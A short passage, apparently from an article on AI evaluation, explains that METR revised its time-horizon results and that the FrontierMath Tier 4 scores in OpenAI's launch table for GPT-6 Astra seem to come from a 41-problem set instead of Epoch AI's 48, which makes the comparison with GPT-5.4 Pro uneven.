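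Outside testers also revise their results, and they don't always have access to the final model. METR revised its time horizons in January and again in March. FrontierMath's problem set has changed too. Epoch AI counts 48 problems in Tier 4, but the percentages in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra fit a set of 41, so Astra's 97.6% and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% probably come from different sets of problems. If the 41 are a subset of the 48, GPT-5.4 Pro's score on them would be at most 44%, which assumes it failed all seven of the other problems. That is still more than 50 points below Astra's score.
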